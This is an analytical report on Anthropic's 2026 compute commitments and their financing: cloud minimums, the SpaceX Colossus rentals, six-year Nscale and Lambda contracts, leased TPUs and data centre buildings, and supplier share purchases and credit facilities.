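Anthropic also depends on these three companies for sales. Businesses can buy Claude through the companies' AI services, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, using an existing account and getting one bill. More than 100,000 organisations use Claude on Bedrock. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that such cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives 47% for 2025, so the share grew quickly and then levelled off.

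Anthropic could therefore lose customers as well as computing capacity in a dispute with one of these cloud providers. Microsoft uses Claude in its Copilot products and developers across Amazon use it, so either company could also hurt Anthropic by switching to its own models.

A prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning of this kind is not evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has mistreated Anthropic. They also have strong reasons to treat it well, because the minimums become revenue only when they deliver the capacity, they earn money from selling Claude, and their shares in Anthropic would lose value if it did badly. Their investments also give them little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, are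 held mainly by "strategic business partners".

The minimums weaken Anthropic's position in one respect. A customer with a complaint can usually threaten to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic can threaten to withhold new business, but it cannot withdraw spending it has already promised unless the supplier is in serious breach.

### Several kinds of chip

Anthropic protects itself against dependence on one supplier mainly by running Claude on several kinds of chip. It named three in October 2025 and added AMD's GPUs as a fourth in the prospectus a year later. Few of its competitors could easily do the same, because moving a large model from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of work.

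Any of these chips can store and multiply the numbers that make up the model, but the software that tells them how to do so is difficult to write. Chips differ in how much memory they have, how they divide up a large multiplication and how fast they exchange results with neighbouring chips. Code that keeps a TPU busy may leave a Trainium chip idle much of the time, so engineers have to write and tune the most important parts separately for each family. They also have to check that the model behaves the same on all of them, since small differences in rounding can add up.

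Once that is done, Anthropic's job-assigning software, which the company calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", can move work between clouds. Answering customers' requests is easier to move, since each request is largely independent and can go wherever there is room. A training run is much harder to move because it needs thousands of chips working together for weeks.

Anthropic says using several clouds makes Claude more reliable for its customers. If one cloud has an outage, others can take over part of the load. A supplier also has more reason to offer a good price for the next contract if it knows Anthropic can use a rival's chips. Claude's presence on all three clouds also helps sales, since a customer who leaves one of them can keep using the model on another.

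But the software can only send work to chips that are available, and Anthropic had little spare capacity in the spring of 2026, when Claude was slow at peak hours. Three of its four kinds of chip also differ in how much independence they give it from the big clouds. Anthropic can rent Nvidia's GPUs from SpaceX or a neocloud, but Trainium comes only from Amazon, and Google designs the TPUs even when Broadcom leases them out.

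The minimums also limit how much Anthropic can save by moving work. In the year discussed above, it used $8 billion of Amazon's services against a minimum of $11 billion. If it had moved $2 billion of that work to Google because the TPUs were a better fit, its usage at Amazon would have fallen to $6 billion and the shortfall payment would have risen to $5 billion. It would still have paid Amazon $11 billion, and if it had already met its minimum at Google, it would also have paid Google for the work it moved.

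## Rented GPU capacity: SpaceX, and six-year contracts signed before the listing

Anthropic was already short of compute in the spring of 2026, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft had yet to build most of the capacity it had promised to buy from them. It therefore also looked for machines that were already running, and found them at SpaceX, at a high price. In August it agreed to rent from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda at roughly half that price, but it had to commit for six years and wait for the machines.

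### SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own model, Grok. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected the deal to let it raise usage limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Later that month Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, announced an extension to a second site, Colossus II, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*.

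Neither company disclosed the terms until 20 May, when SpaceX published the prospectus for its own share sale. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) sets a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June while capacity builds up, and includes a 90-day exit clause. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that SpaceX's final prospectus in June put the number of GPUs at about 325,000 and added that neither side could give notice in the first three months.

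At the full rate, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each GPU, or a little over $5 an hour. If 325,000 GPUs draw about 0.5 gigawatts, as estimated earlier, the price is about $30 billion per gigawatt-year. The Nscale contract costs about $16 billion per gigawatt-year, and 22V Research (2026) gives the same rate for both Nscale and Lambda. The power estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly two to remove the difference. Nscale will also supply newer chips that do more work per watt, so the price gap per unit of computing is probably wider.

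SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a way to earn money from computing capacity it was not using. It also wanted to be able to take that capacity back, and Musk wrote on X on 28 May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The next day, staff at the US securities regulator asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts publicly. SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could end them and SpaceX could easily rent the machines to someone else or use them for its own models.

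The exit clause therefore protects Anthropic but also means it could lose this capacity. If Musk decides to use the machines for Grok, Anthropic will have about three months to replace them, far less time than it takes to build a data centre.

### What a $120.5 billion ceiling means

The most Anthropic could pay SpaceX nearly tripled between May and October.

| Document | Ceiling | Monthly payment at full capacity | Earliest exit |
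|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, May and June 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, September 2026 | $84.5 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's public prospectus, 26 October 2026 | $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion | April and May 2027 |

*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, gives the September figure and adds that the notice period was still 90 days. In the October prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX since May and that it expected the full capacity in December. The monthly payment rose about 2.5 times and the ceiling about 2.7 times, so nearly all of the increase in the ceiling comes from larger monthly bills. Anthropic did not disclose how many GPUs it was renting. Some of the additional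 GPUs may be at Colossus II, where Musk planned to have more than a million running by the end of the year.

The two companies also delayed when either could leave. They now have two agreements, and neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side must still give 90 days' notice to leave.

Anthropic would pay the whole $120.5 billion only if neither company gave notice for about three years. After March 2027 it could leave at any time for the cost of one notice period:

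3 months × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion

That is less than 8% of the ceiling. Leaving as early as possible would cost more, because Anthropic would have to pay from December until early April on one agreement and until the end of May on the other. It has not disclosed how the payments are split between the two, but four to six months at the full rate would total $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion.

Anthropic owes Amazon the full $110.0 billion minimum in their contract, whereas the SpaceX figure of similar size is a ceiling. The Information's tally also combines the two kinds of figure, because it includes SpaceX's full $45 billion. Counting only the $3.75 billion that one notice period would then have cost would have reduced the total from $517 billion to about $476 billion.

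In practice, Anthropic would find it hard to leave SpaceX soon, because it would first need to replace a very large amount of capacity. From December, the SpaceX bill alone should nearly match the total Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $3.3 billion a month.

SpaceX would lose a lot too. A customer it calls only "Customer B" brought in 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could easily find other customers, but at that point it would have had to replace $1.25 billion a month, and few companies could pay $3.1 billion a month.

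### The price of having signed too little

Anthropic did not name the suppliers of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought at higher prices in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the amount matches SpaceX's revenue from Customer B, but does not treat the match as proof that SpaceX was the supplier. The match and Bloomberg's report together make SpaceX the likely source of most of this compute.

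Anthropic also did not publish the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the premium was about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion, and if it cost twice as much, $2.5 billion. SpaceX's price compared with Nscale's suggests a premium near the higher figure. Either amount would be larger than the $567 million operating loss Anthropic reported for the quarter.

Compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. The compute bill rose by $4.3 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, an increase of about 80 cents in compute spending for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of that spending went into training models that had not yet generated revenue.

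In hindsight, Anthropic would have paid less if it had signed more long contracts in 2024 or 2025. But its plan for tenfold growth was already very aggressive, and if it had bought capacity for faster growth that didn't happen, it would have had to pay for idle machines. By the summer of 2026, it could only rent at a high price or ration Claude. Renting was probably the better choice, because slow service could have sent customers to OpenAI or Google permanently.

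Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the data centres it leases for itself begin to open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would end the SpaceX contracts first, because they are expensive and easy to end.

### Nscale and Lambda

Nscale is a London company that an Australian bitcoin-mining business spun off in 2024. CNBC reported its six-year, $45 billion contract with Anthropic on 26 August 2026, citing unnamed sources. According to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, the 460 megawatts of capacity will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, starting at the end of 2027. Nscale would not confirm the details at the time. Three weeks later it filed its own prospectus, which put the agreements at up to $44.6 billion, close to the leaked figure that The Information had counted.

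The contract is enormous for Nscale. It averages $7.4 billion a year, while the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nscale had installed 25,000 GPUs across all its sites.

Nscale also has to raise the money to build the capacity it has sold. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September no lender or investor had committed to finance the Anthropic project. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) cites the November version of the prospectus, which said the campus needed at least $30 billion more. Nscale has promised Anthropic only that it will use its "best efforts" to raise that money.

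Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses construction milestones or fails to keep the computing available, according to *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* (李), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Nscale's lack of financing does not seem to have deterred Anthropic. *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026) describes talks in October about another contract of the same size. In mid-November, Nscale still put its business with Anthropic at about $44.6 billion, so the two had probably not yet signed the second contract.

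Lambda is a Californian neocloud. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on one unnamed source, reports that the $35 billion deal involves a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, which the former cryptocurrency miner Hut 8 is developing. A source told AFP that this deal also runs for six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Lambda will install Nvidia chips in Hut 8's building, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) puts at roughly 350 megawatts. If Anthropic takes all of that capacity, it will pay about $16.7 billion per gigawatt-year, close to Nscale's price.

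Anthropic may have agreed to buy more from Lambda than the $35 billion the press reported. Its draft prospectus put Nscale and Lambda together at up to $86 billion, according to Parekh, which leaves about $41 billion for Lambda after subtracting Nscale's $44.6 billion. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment would end if Lambda failed to secure the lease on its building. That is almost the same as the reported amount, so the whole Texas deal probably depended on the lease.

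These contracts will not quickly replace the SpaceX capacity if Anthropic loses it. SpaceX could take back its first machines in April 2027, but Nscale does not expect to deliver until the end of that year. If SpaceX took them back then, Anthropic would need other capacity for about eight months, probably at short-term prices again.

### CoreWeave, Akamai and Volta Infra

Anthropic's other neocloud contracts with known prices are much smaller. For example, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, announced a $6.8 billion agreement on 10 April 2026. Akamai, whose deal has no known price, mainly delivers websites and video quickly for other companies.

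Volta Infra's contract in Norway covers the same kind of chip and the same six-year term as Nscale's, but costs almost a quarter less per gigawatt-year. Cheap hydroelectric power explains little of that difference. One gigawatt running for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $440 million at $50 each, so even free electricity would account for only about an eighth of the $3.8 billion gap. The two suppliers may be providing different amounts of equipment and service, or Volta may have accepted a lower profit to win the customer.

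### Six years with the same chips

Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years: Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. A six-year contract that starts at the end of 2027 lasts until the end of 2033. If Nvidia keeps up that pace, Anthropic will still be paying for Rubin chips after three newer generations have come out.

Anthropic usually commits to chips for less time than that. Forlini reports that it leases chips for its own data centres for five years. Electricity does not become obsolete as chips do, and power arrangements can last much longer, up to 20 years according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

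During the six years, Anthropic bears most of the risk that the chips become obsolete. If a rival can do the same work on newer chips for a third of the cost, Anthropic still owes the agreed rent. When the contract ends, Nscale or Lambda has to find another use for the old machines, and its lenders may lose money if it borrowed against the machines' future value. Nscale expects at most $44.6 billion from Anthropic and still has to find at least $30 billion for the campus, before interest and running costs, so it needs to earn back most of its investment before the contract ends.

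A simple example shows what Anthropic is betting on. Suppose it rented at SpaceX's price of $30 billion per gigawatt-year, and the market price then fell by 25% a year:

| Year | Falling market price | Nscale's fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.0 billion | $16 billion |
| 2 | $22.5 billion | $16 billion |
| 3 | $16.9 billion | $16 billion |
| 4 | $12.7 billion | $16 billion |
| 5 | $9.5 billion | $16 billion |
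| 6 | $7.1 billion | $16 billion |
| Average | $16.4 billion | $16 billion |

Over six years, the fixed contract and a series of short rentals cost almost the same. The fixed contract is much cheaper at first but more than twice as expensive by the end. If prices fall faster than 25% a year, short rentals will turn out to have been the better choice for Anthropic. If the shortage continues, the six-year price will be low compared with the market.

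The market in 2026 favoured long contracts. Colossus 1 runs mostly on Hopper chips, a design that was already four years old when Anthropic agreed to pay about $5 an hour for each GPU. Old chips can still be used to serve customers, and when computing is scarce somebody will rent them. When OpenAI dropped out of Nscale's projects in Norway and Britain in April, Microsoft took over the Norwegian one and Google planned to step in at the British one. But all of this happened during a shortage, and suppliers are building a lot of capacity that will open before 2033.

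### Signing just before a share sale

Anthropic and Nscale were both preparing to sell shares when they made their deal. Nscale had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in February, and Anthropic had submitted its own by June. Nscale published its prospectus on 18 September, 23 days after the press reported the contract.

The contract clearly helped Nscale's presentation to investors. Anthropic accounted for 43% of the $103.4 billion in customer contracts that Nscale listed, and Microsoft for most of the rest. Press reports said Nscale hoped for a valuation of between $16 billion and $35 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *What the Price Believes* that delivering the contracts Nscale had already signed would justify about $16 billion, and that anything higher assumes Nscale can fill and finance Monarch.

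The benefit to Anthropic is less obvious. It could show investors that it had capacity for further growth, after visibly running short in the spring, but it also took on more obligations for them to worry about. In *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute*, a commentary on the Lambda deal, Ehsan (2026) points out that Anthropic had not raised the money and cites an analyst who thought it could pay only by selling shares. That seems too strong for this contract alone, which averages less than $6 billion a year, because Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The argument is stronger when applied to all of Anthropic's commitments together.

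Neither company has given its share sale as a reason for signing in August. Anthropic said it signed the SpaceX deal because of demand for Claude, and the same shortage of computing capacity is enough to explain the contracts with Nscale and Lambda. Nscale had a strong incentive to sign before it published its prospectus. That may have helped Anthropic get a better price, but no public document shows that it did.

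## Leased chips, leased buildings and Anthropic Direct

Nscale and Lambda have agreed to supply Anthropic with complete computer systems. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic instead leases chips from one firm and a building from another, and pays a contractor to run the site. This lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on the big cloud providers, but it also has to deal with problems that a cloud provider would normally handle, such as chips that arrive after the building is finished or become outdated long before the building's lease ends.

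### Buildings first, chips later

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic usually arranges its computing only 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which is too late to start building a large data centre. The company therefore leases buildings early and delays the larger commitment to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. For a building due to open at the end of 2028, Anthropic could sign the lease in 2026 and decide in the second half of 2027 whether to fill it with TPUs or GPUs from Nvidia or AMD. By then it would know more about demand for Claude and which chips work best.

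Different chips need different cooling and power equipment, and late changes to a building are expensive. So Global Data Center Hub is probably oversimplifying when it argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are ready when it opens.

The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026. Under the arrangement in the prospectus, Forlini reports, outside partners find the land and power and then manage the sites. One partner is Fluidstack, which the prospectus names as a provider of development and operations services. Early reports suggested that Anthropic would do more of this work itself. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, from June 2026, describes a plan to lease and operate data centres. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* reports that the company hired former Google managers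 and discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts over several years.

### Chips from Broadcom

Most of the money in Anthropic's known equipment leases is for TPUs. Its September draft prospectus listed about $161.2 billion of leases related to Broadcom, and KSL reports that neither side can cancel them unless there is a default. Anthropic therefore cannot return the chips if demand falls or a rival's chips turn out to be better, but it also cannot lose them at three months' notice, as it could lose its GPUs at SpaceX.

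A company called AI XPV Platform owns the chips in the five-year TPU lease that Epoch AI described. The racks arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

The public prospectus seems to give a lower figure for the chip rent. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, "excluding interest". *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), published the same day, puts the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion. Neither article explains the $36.0 billion difference.

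The most likely reason is interest. An equipment lease works much like a loan, because the rent has to cover the price of the chips and a return for whoever paid for them. If the chips cost $125.2 billion and the rent including interest is $161.2 billion, equal quarterly payments over five years imply an interest rate of about 10%. Rijo reports a similar rate, 9%, on the notes that Broadcom will accept in place of some of the rent.

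The larger figure may instead cover more chips. AI XPV Platform's debt is $34.5 billion, almost the same as the gap between the two totals, so they would nearly match if KSL's figure included that lease and Forlini's left it out.

The capacity figures fit either explanation. Broadcom's share of the April 2026 agreement was about 3.5 gigawatts, so $125.2 billion works out to $35.8 billion per gigawatt. AI XPV Platform borrowed a similar amount per gigawatt, $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt. The $125.2 billion is therefore probably part of the $161.2 billion, and adding the two would count the same chips twice.

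The $125.2 billion is also easy to confuse with the estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for later TPU capacity. Zinner notes that the prospectus excludes the latter from its table of commitments.

### Chips from AMD

On 22 July 2026 AMD and Anthropic announced a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs. The draft prospectus valued the deal at more than $20 billion, which looks low for that much capacity. At the price of the TPU lease, 2 gigawatts of chips would cost about $69 billion, and $20 billion would pay for roughly 0.6 gigawatts. As with Amazon, the dollar figure is probably a minimum and the capacity a maximum.

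*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes the AMD deal as a purchase, which would make Anthropic the owner of a large number of AI chips. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, the amended prospectus makes the commitment depend on "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". Because the financing was not settled, a leasing company could still buy the chips and rent them to Anthropic, as happened with the TPUs. AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

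### The landlords

Most of the $50 billion in Anthropic's Fluidstack programme seems to be for chips. Epoch AI traced about $15.2 billion of loans for five Fluidstack sites and $34.5 billion for the TPUs, or $49.7 billion in total. The close match may be partly luck, because loans rarely cover a project's whole cost. Still, another possibility is that the first TPU lease could be part of the $50 billion that The Information lists under Fluidstack.

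| Site | Developer | Capacity | Who leases it to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | Fluidstack |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | Fluidstack |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | Fluidstack |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Fluidstack |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | Fluidstack |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | TeraWulf |
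| Riot's site | Riot Platforms | 191 MW | Riot Platforms |
| Total | | 2,020 MW | |

TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 and Riot started as bitcoin miners. Mining bitcoin takes a lot of electricity, so they already had large power connections, which can take years to get.

Anthropic is a subtenant at the Fluidstack sites. For example, TeraWulf builds Lake Mariner and owns it through project companies. Fluidstack rents the finished buildings for ten years, with two five-year extension options, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services.

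In Kentucky, Anthropic leases directly from the owner. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of TeraWulf's filing of 6 July 2026, the landlord is Raylan Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, and the handover is due between late 2027 and early 2028. Leasing directly means Anthropic doesn't pay Fluidstack a margin on the rent, but Anthropic itself is now bound for twenty years.

Riot's lease is also with Anthropic, which added two investors as landlords in August. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will fund and own new data centres in the United States and rent them to Anthropic.

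The seven sites in the table add up to about a fifth of the 10 gigawatts that Anthropic discussed, and they are too small for all the chips it has leased. The first TPU lease alone would fill most of the Fluidstack space, which leaves well under 1.5 gigawatts for the 3.5 gigawatts of chips in the April agreement. Either Google will house many of those chips in its own buildings, or Anthropic has leased sites it has not named. The second is quite possible, since Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements with developers by June.

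### Paying for the power

Anthropic's longest contracts are for electricity and the sites that depend on it. Global Data Center Hub reports that the twenty-year contracts include annual price increases and take-or-pay payments.

Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations. Better Data Center Project calls this approach "bring your own power" and finds it increasingly common, because developers do not want to rely only on utilities. Anthropic will pay for the fuel at whatever price the supplier is charged, with no upper limit, but will not own the gas supply.

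The missing limit is a modest risk because fuel is a small part of the total cost. If gas rose from $4 to $8 per million British thermal units, running a gigawatt of capacity all year would cost about $280 million more, assuming a plant of ordinary efficiency. The chips and the building for that gigawatt cost more than $9 billion a year. A fixed twenty-year payment for power that Anthropic no longer needs would hurt it far more than expensive gas.

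Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre landlord's contract to buy power, so it may have to pay if the landlord cannot. It has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. That cost is hard to predict, partly because it is difficult to show why a region's electricity prices rose.

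### Is it cheaper than the cloud?

Anthropic has not published a price comparison, so this one is rough. The earlier estimate for chips and a building was a little over $9 billion per gigawatt-year. Interest at 6% would add about $1 billion and electricity about $0.4 billion, for a total of roughly $11 billion. Using the $161.2 billion for 3.5 gigawatts instead, with interest included, gives about $12 billion.

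Nscale charges about $16 billion for a full service, so leasing the parts looks a quarter to a third cheaper. The real saving is likely to be smaller, because the estimate leaves out the fees of the companies that run the sites and because some of the price difference comes from Nscale's use of Nvidia chips. SpaceX charges about $30 billion, so Anthropic would save a lot compared with that price even if the estimate were several billion dollars too low.

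Leasing also gives Anthropic more control. The company said the Fluidstack sites are custom built for its workloads, whereas a cloud provider designs its buildings for many customers. A landlord such as TeraWulf also has no AI model of its own that might need the space.

But Anthropic still depends on its rivals to some extent. Google designs the TPUs and has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent at the five sites. Baltimore Star reports that Anthropic also discussed getting financial support from Google for its own leases. The Decoder explains that a start-up without a strong credit rating needs powerful partners for projects of this size.

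With separate leases, Anthropic also has to coordinate the delivery of chips and buildings. If the Kentucky building were ready before the chips, it would cost Anthropic about $80 million a month at Riot's price while it stood empty. If the chips came first, Anthropic could be paying for machines it had nowhere to plug in. When Amazon is late with a data centre, Anthropic has less computing than it planned, but it does not have to pay rent on Amazon's empty building.

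### Five-year chips in a twenty-year building

To use a building for a full twenty-year lease, Anthropic would have to fill it with chips four times.

When a chip lease ends, Anthropic could try to keep the old chips at a lower rent or lease newer ones. If it did neither, it would stop paying for chips but would still owe rent on the building.

| Buildings | Length of lease | Total rent | Still owed after five years |
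|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, 0.191 GW | 20 years (assumed) | $9.1 billion | $6.8 billion |
| TeraWulf in Kentucky, 0.401 GW | 20 years | About $19 billion | About $14 billion |
| Five Fluidstack sites, 1.43 GW | 10 years (assumed) | About $34 billion | About $17 billion |

Only Riot's total comes from a published price. The other totals are calculated from Riot's rate per gigawatt-year, and the Fluidstack row assumes that all five sites have the same initial term as Lake Mariner. The table also assumes that the chips arrive on the first day and that the rent stays level.

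On these assumptions, Anthropic would still owe about $38 billion for roughly 2 gigawatts of buildings without any chips in them, about as much as it would spend on all compute and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If rents rise every year, more of the total is due late in the lease. With increases of 3% a year, about 80% of the rent on a twenty-year lease is due after the fifth year, compared with 75% if the rent is level. Long power contracts would add to the amount owed.

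The mismatch is still a sensible way to divide the risk. Chips go out of date much sooner than buildings, so committing to them for twenty years as well would be worse. The building also accounts for only about a quarter of the annual cost of chips and building together. Fifteen years of rent on a one-gigawatt building costs about $36 billion, only slightly more than its first five-year supply of chips.

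Anthropic could also find another tenant, if its landlord agreed. In 2026 that would have been easy, because powered sites were scarce. But Anthropic would be most likely to leave a building empty after a fall in demand for AI, when other companies would also be trying to get rid of space. In that situation, Fluidstack's option to extend at Lake Mariner is worth more than a fixed twenty-year lease, because Fluidstack can leave after ten years.

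If the shortage continues, the long leases could become valuable, because Anthropic would have space and power at prices set in 2026 while competitors paid the market price at the time.

### $482 million spent and $321.4 billion promised

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Both figures come from Global Data Center Hub's reading of the October prospectus.

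The $321.4 billion in rent is more than 600 times the $482 million spent on property and equipment, but Anthropic will pay the rent over many years, and the $482 million covers only six months. Spending on property and equipment is still a poor guide to the size of Anthropic's expansion, because when AI XPV Platform buys a rack of TPUs or TeraWulf puts up a building, the cost appears in that company's accounts. Anthropic expects to do more of this spending itself in future.

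The Broadcom leases probably make up a large share of the $321.4 billion. If Anthropic had signed all $161.2 billion of them by the end of June and none had started, they would account for half. The remaining $160 billion or so would be enough to rent about 3.4 gigawatts of buildings for twenty years at Riot's price. That is more than all the sites in the table above combined, and Anthropic agreed to Riot's lease only after June. The remainder may include other chips, or power contracts that count as leases under accounting rules. But its size also suggests that Anthropic had far more buildings under lease than The Information could find, since the September tally included only about $59 billion for Fluidstack and Riot together.

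The leases are due to start between 2026 and 2028, when the future rent will move onto Anthropic's balance sheet. The company will therefore look much more indebted by 2028, even if it signs nothing new.

That depends on whether the owners can deliver. Many of them have to borrow first, and Anthropic warns in the amended prospectus that if financing becomes unavailable, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

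## Who finances the build-out: supplier investment, guarantees and private credit

The companies that own Anthropic's leased chips and buildings have to pay for them before the rent starts. A developer may spend two years on a data centre before a tenant moves in, and chip makers want payment on delivery. Anthropic then pays rent over five years or more. Banks, insurers and private credit funds (which lend investors' money directly to companies) have enough capital to cover the wait, but they prefer borrowers with a long record of steady profits. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion data centre programme in November 2025, its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

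Money for the build-out comes from three sources besides Anthropic's own revenue. Suppliers buy its shares, suppliers lend to it or guarantee payments, and outside lenders fund companies that buy chips and lease them to Anthropic.

### Suppliers that bought shares

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, when Anthropic signed its ten-year cloud contract, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Google committed up to $40 billion the same month, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Nvidia and Microsoft had promised their investments in November 2025, as part of the Azure deal.

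Suppliers invested some of this money only when Anthropic listed. Seven of them bought $26.0 billion of shares directly from the company at the offering price of $83, in addition to the shares sold to the public, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus.

| Supplier | Promised | Known payments up to the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $40 billion, April 2026 | $10 billion in spring 2026, $10 billion at the listing |
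| Amazon | $8 billion by 2025, then up to $25 billion in April 2026 | $13 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | $10 billion at the listing |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion, July 2026 | $2.5 billion at the listing |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, November 2025 | $1 billion at the listing |
| Broadcom | — | $1 billion at the listing |
| Micron | — | $1 billion at the listing |
| TSMC | — | $0.5 billion at the listing |

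These payments come to $49 billion. The true total is higher, because Google already owned about 14% of Anthropic before April and Microsoft may have paid part of its $5 billion earlier. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia's purchase fulfils the promise it made a year earlier, but neither company has confirmed this.

*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. That amount matches the $5 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google promised in April, so those promises are easy to count twice. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part in the round.

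Amazon's early investment in Anthropic included notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, which convert into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each. Those shares were worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price, but a cap on Amazon's ownership delays most of the conversion.

### What the $42 billion, $20 billion and $15 billion are

The October prospectus also included $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, which Forlini describes as "potential financing". These are the maximum amounts Anthropic could draw later, each under its own conditions. It had not yet received the money.

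Amazon's $15 billion appears to be a credit facility that Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report. The facility becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and it expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Before the listing, Anthropic would have given Amazon convertible notes in return for the money. Now it gives common stock, so the facility works like an agreement to sell shares to Amazon later. Amazon also had an option to invest $5 billion in a future funding round. The facility and the option add up to the $20 billion Amazon promised in April.

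Google exercised an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing, which leaves $20 billion of the $30 billion it made conditional in April. According to Rijo, Anthropic's revenue determines whether it can get the conditional money, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. Google's funding should therefore be easiest to get when Anthropic is growing quickly and needs it least. Amazon's funding depends on Amazon's own deliveries, so a late data centre could delay both the computing and the money.

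Broadcom's $42 billion consists of notes, or promises to pay later, that it agreed on 31 March 2026 to accept from Anthropic for part of the chip rent. Anthropic won't receive any of this money as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

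Broadcom could also convert the notes into Anthropic shares or bring in another lender, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. If it converted them, Anthropic would in effect have paid part of its rent in shares. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion chip lease, though Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its listing.

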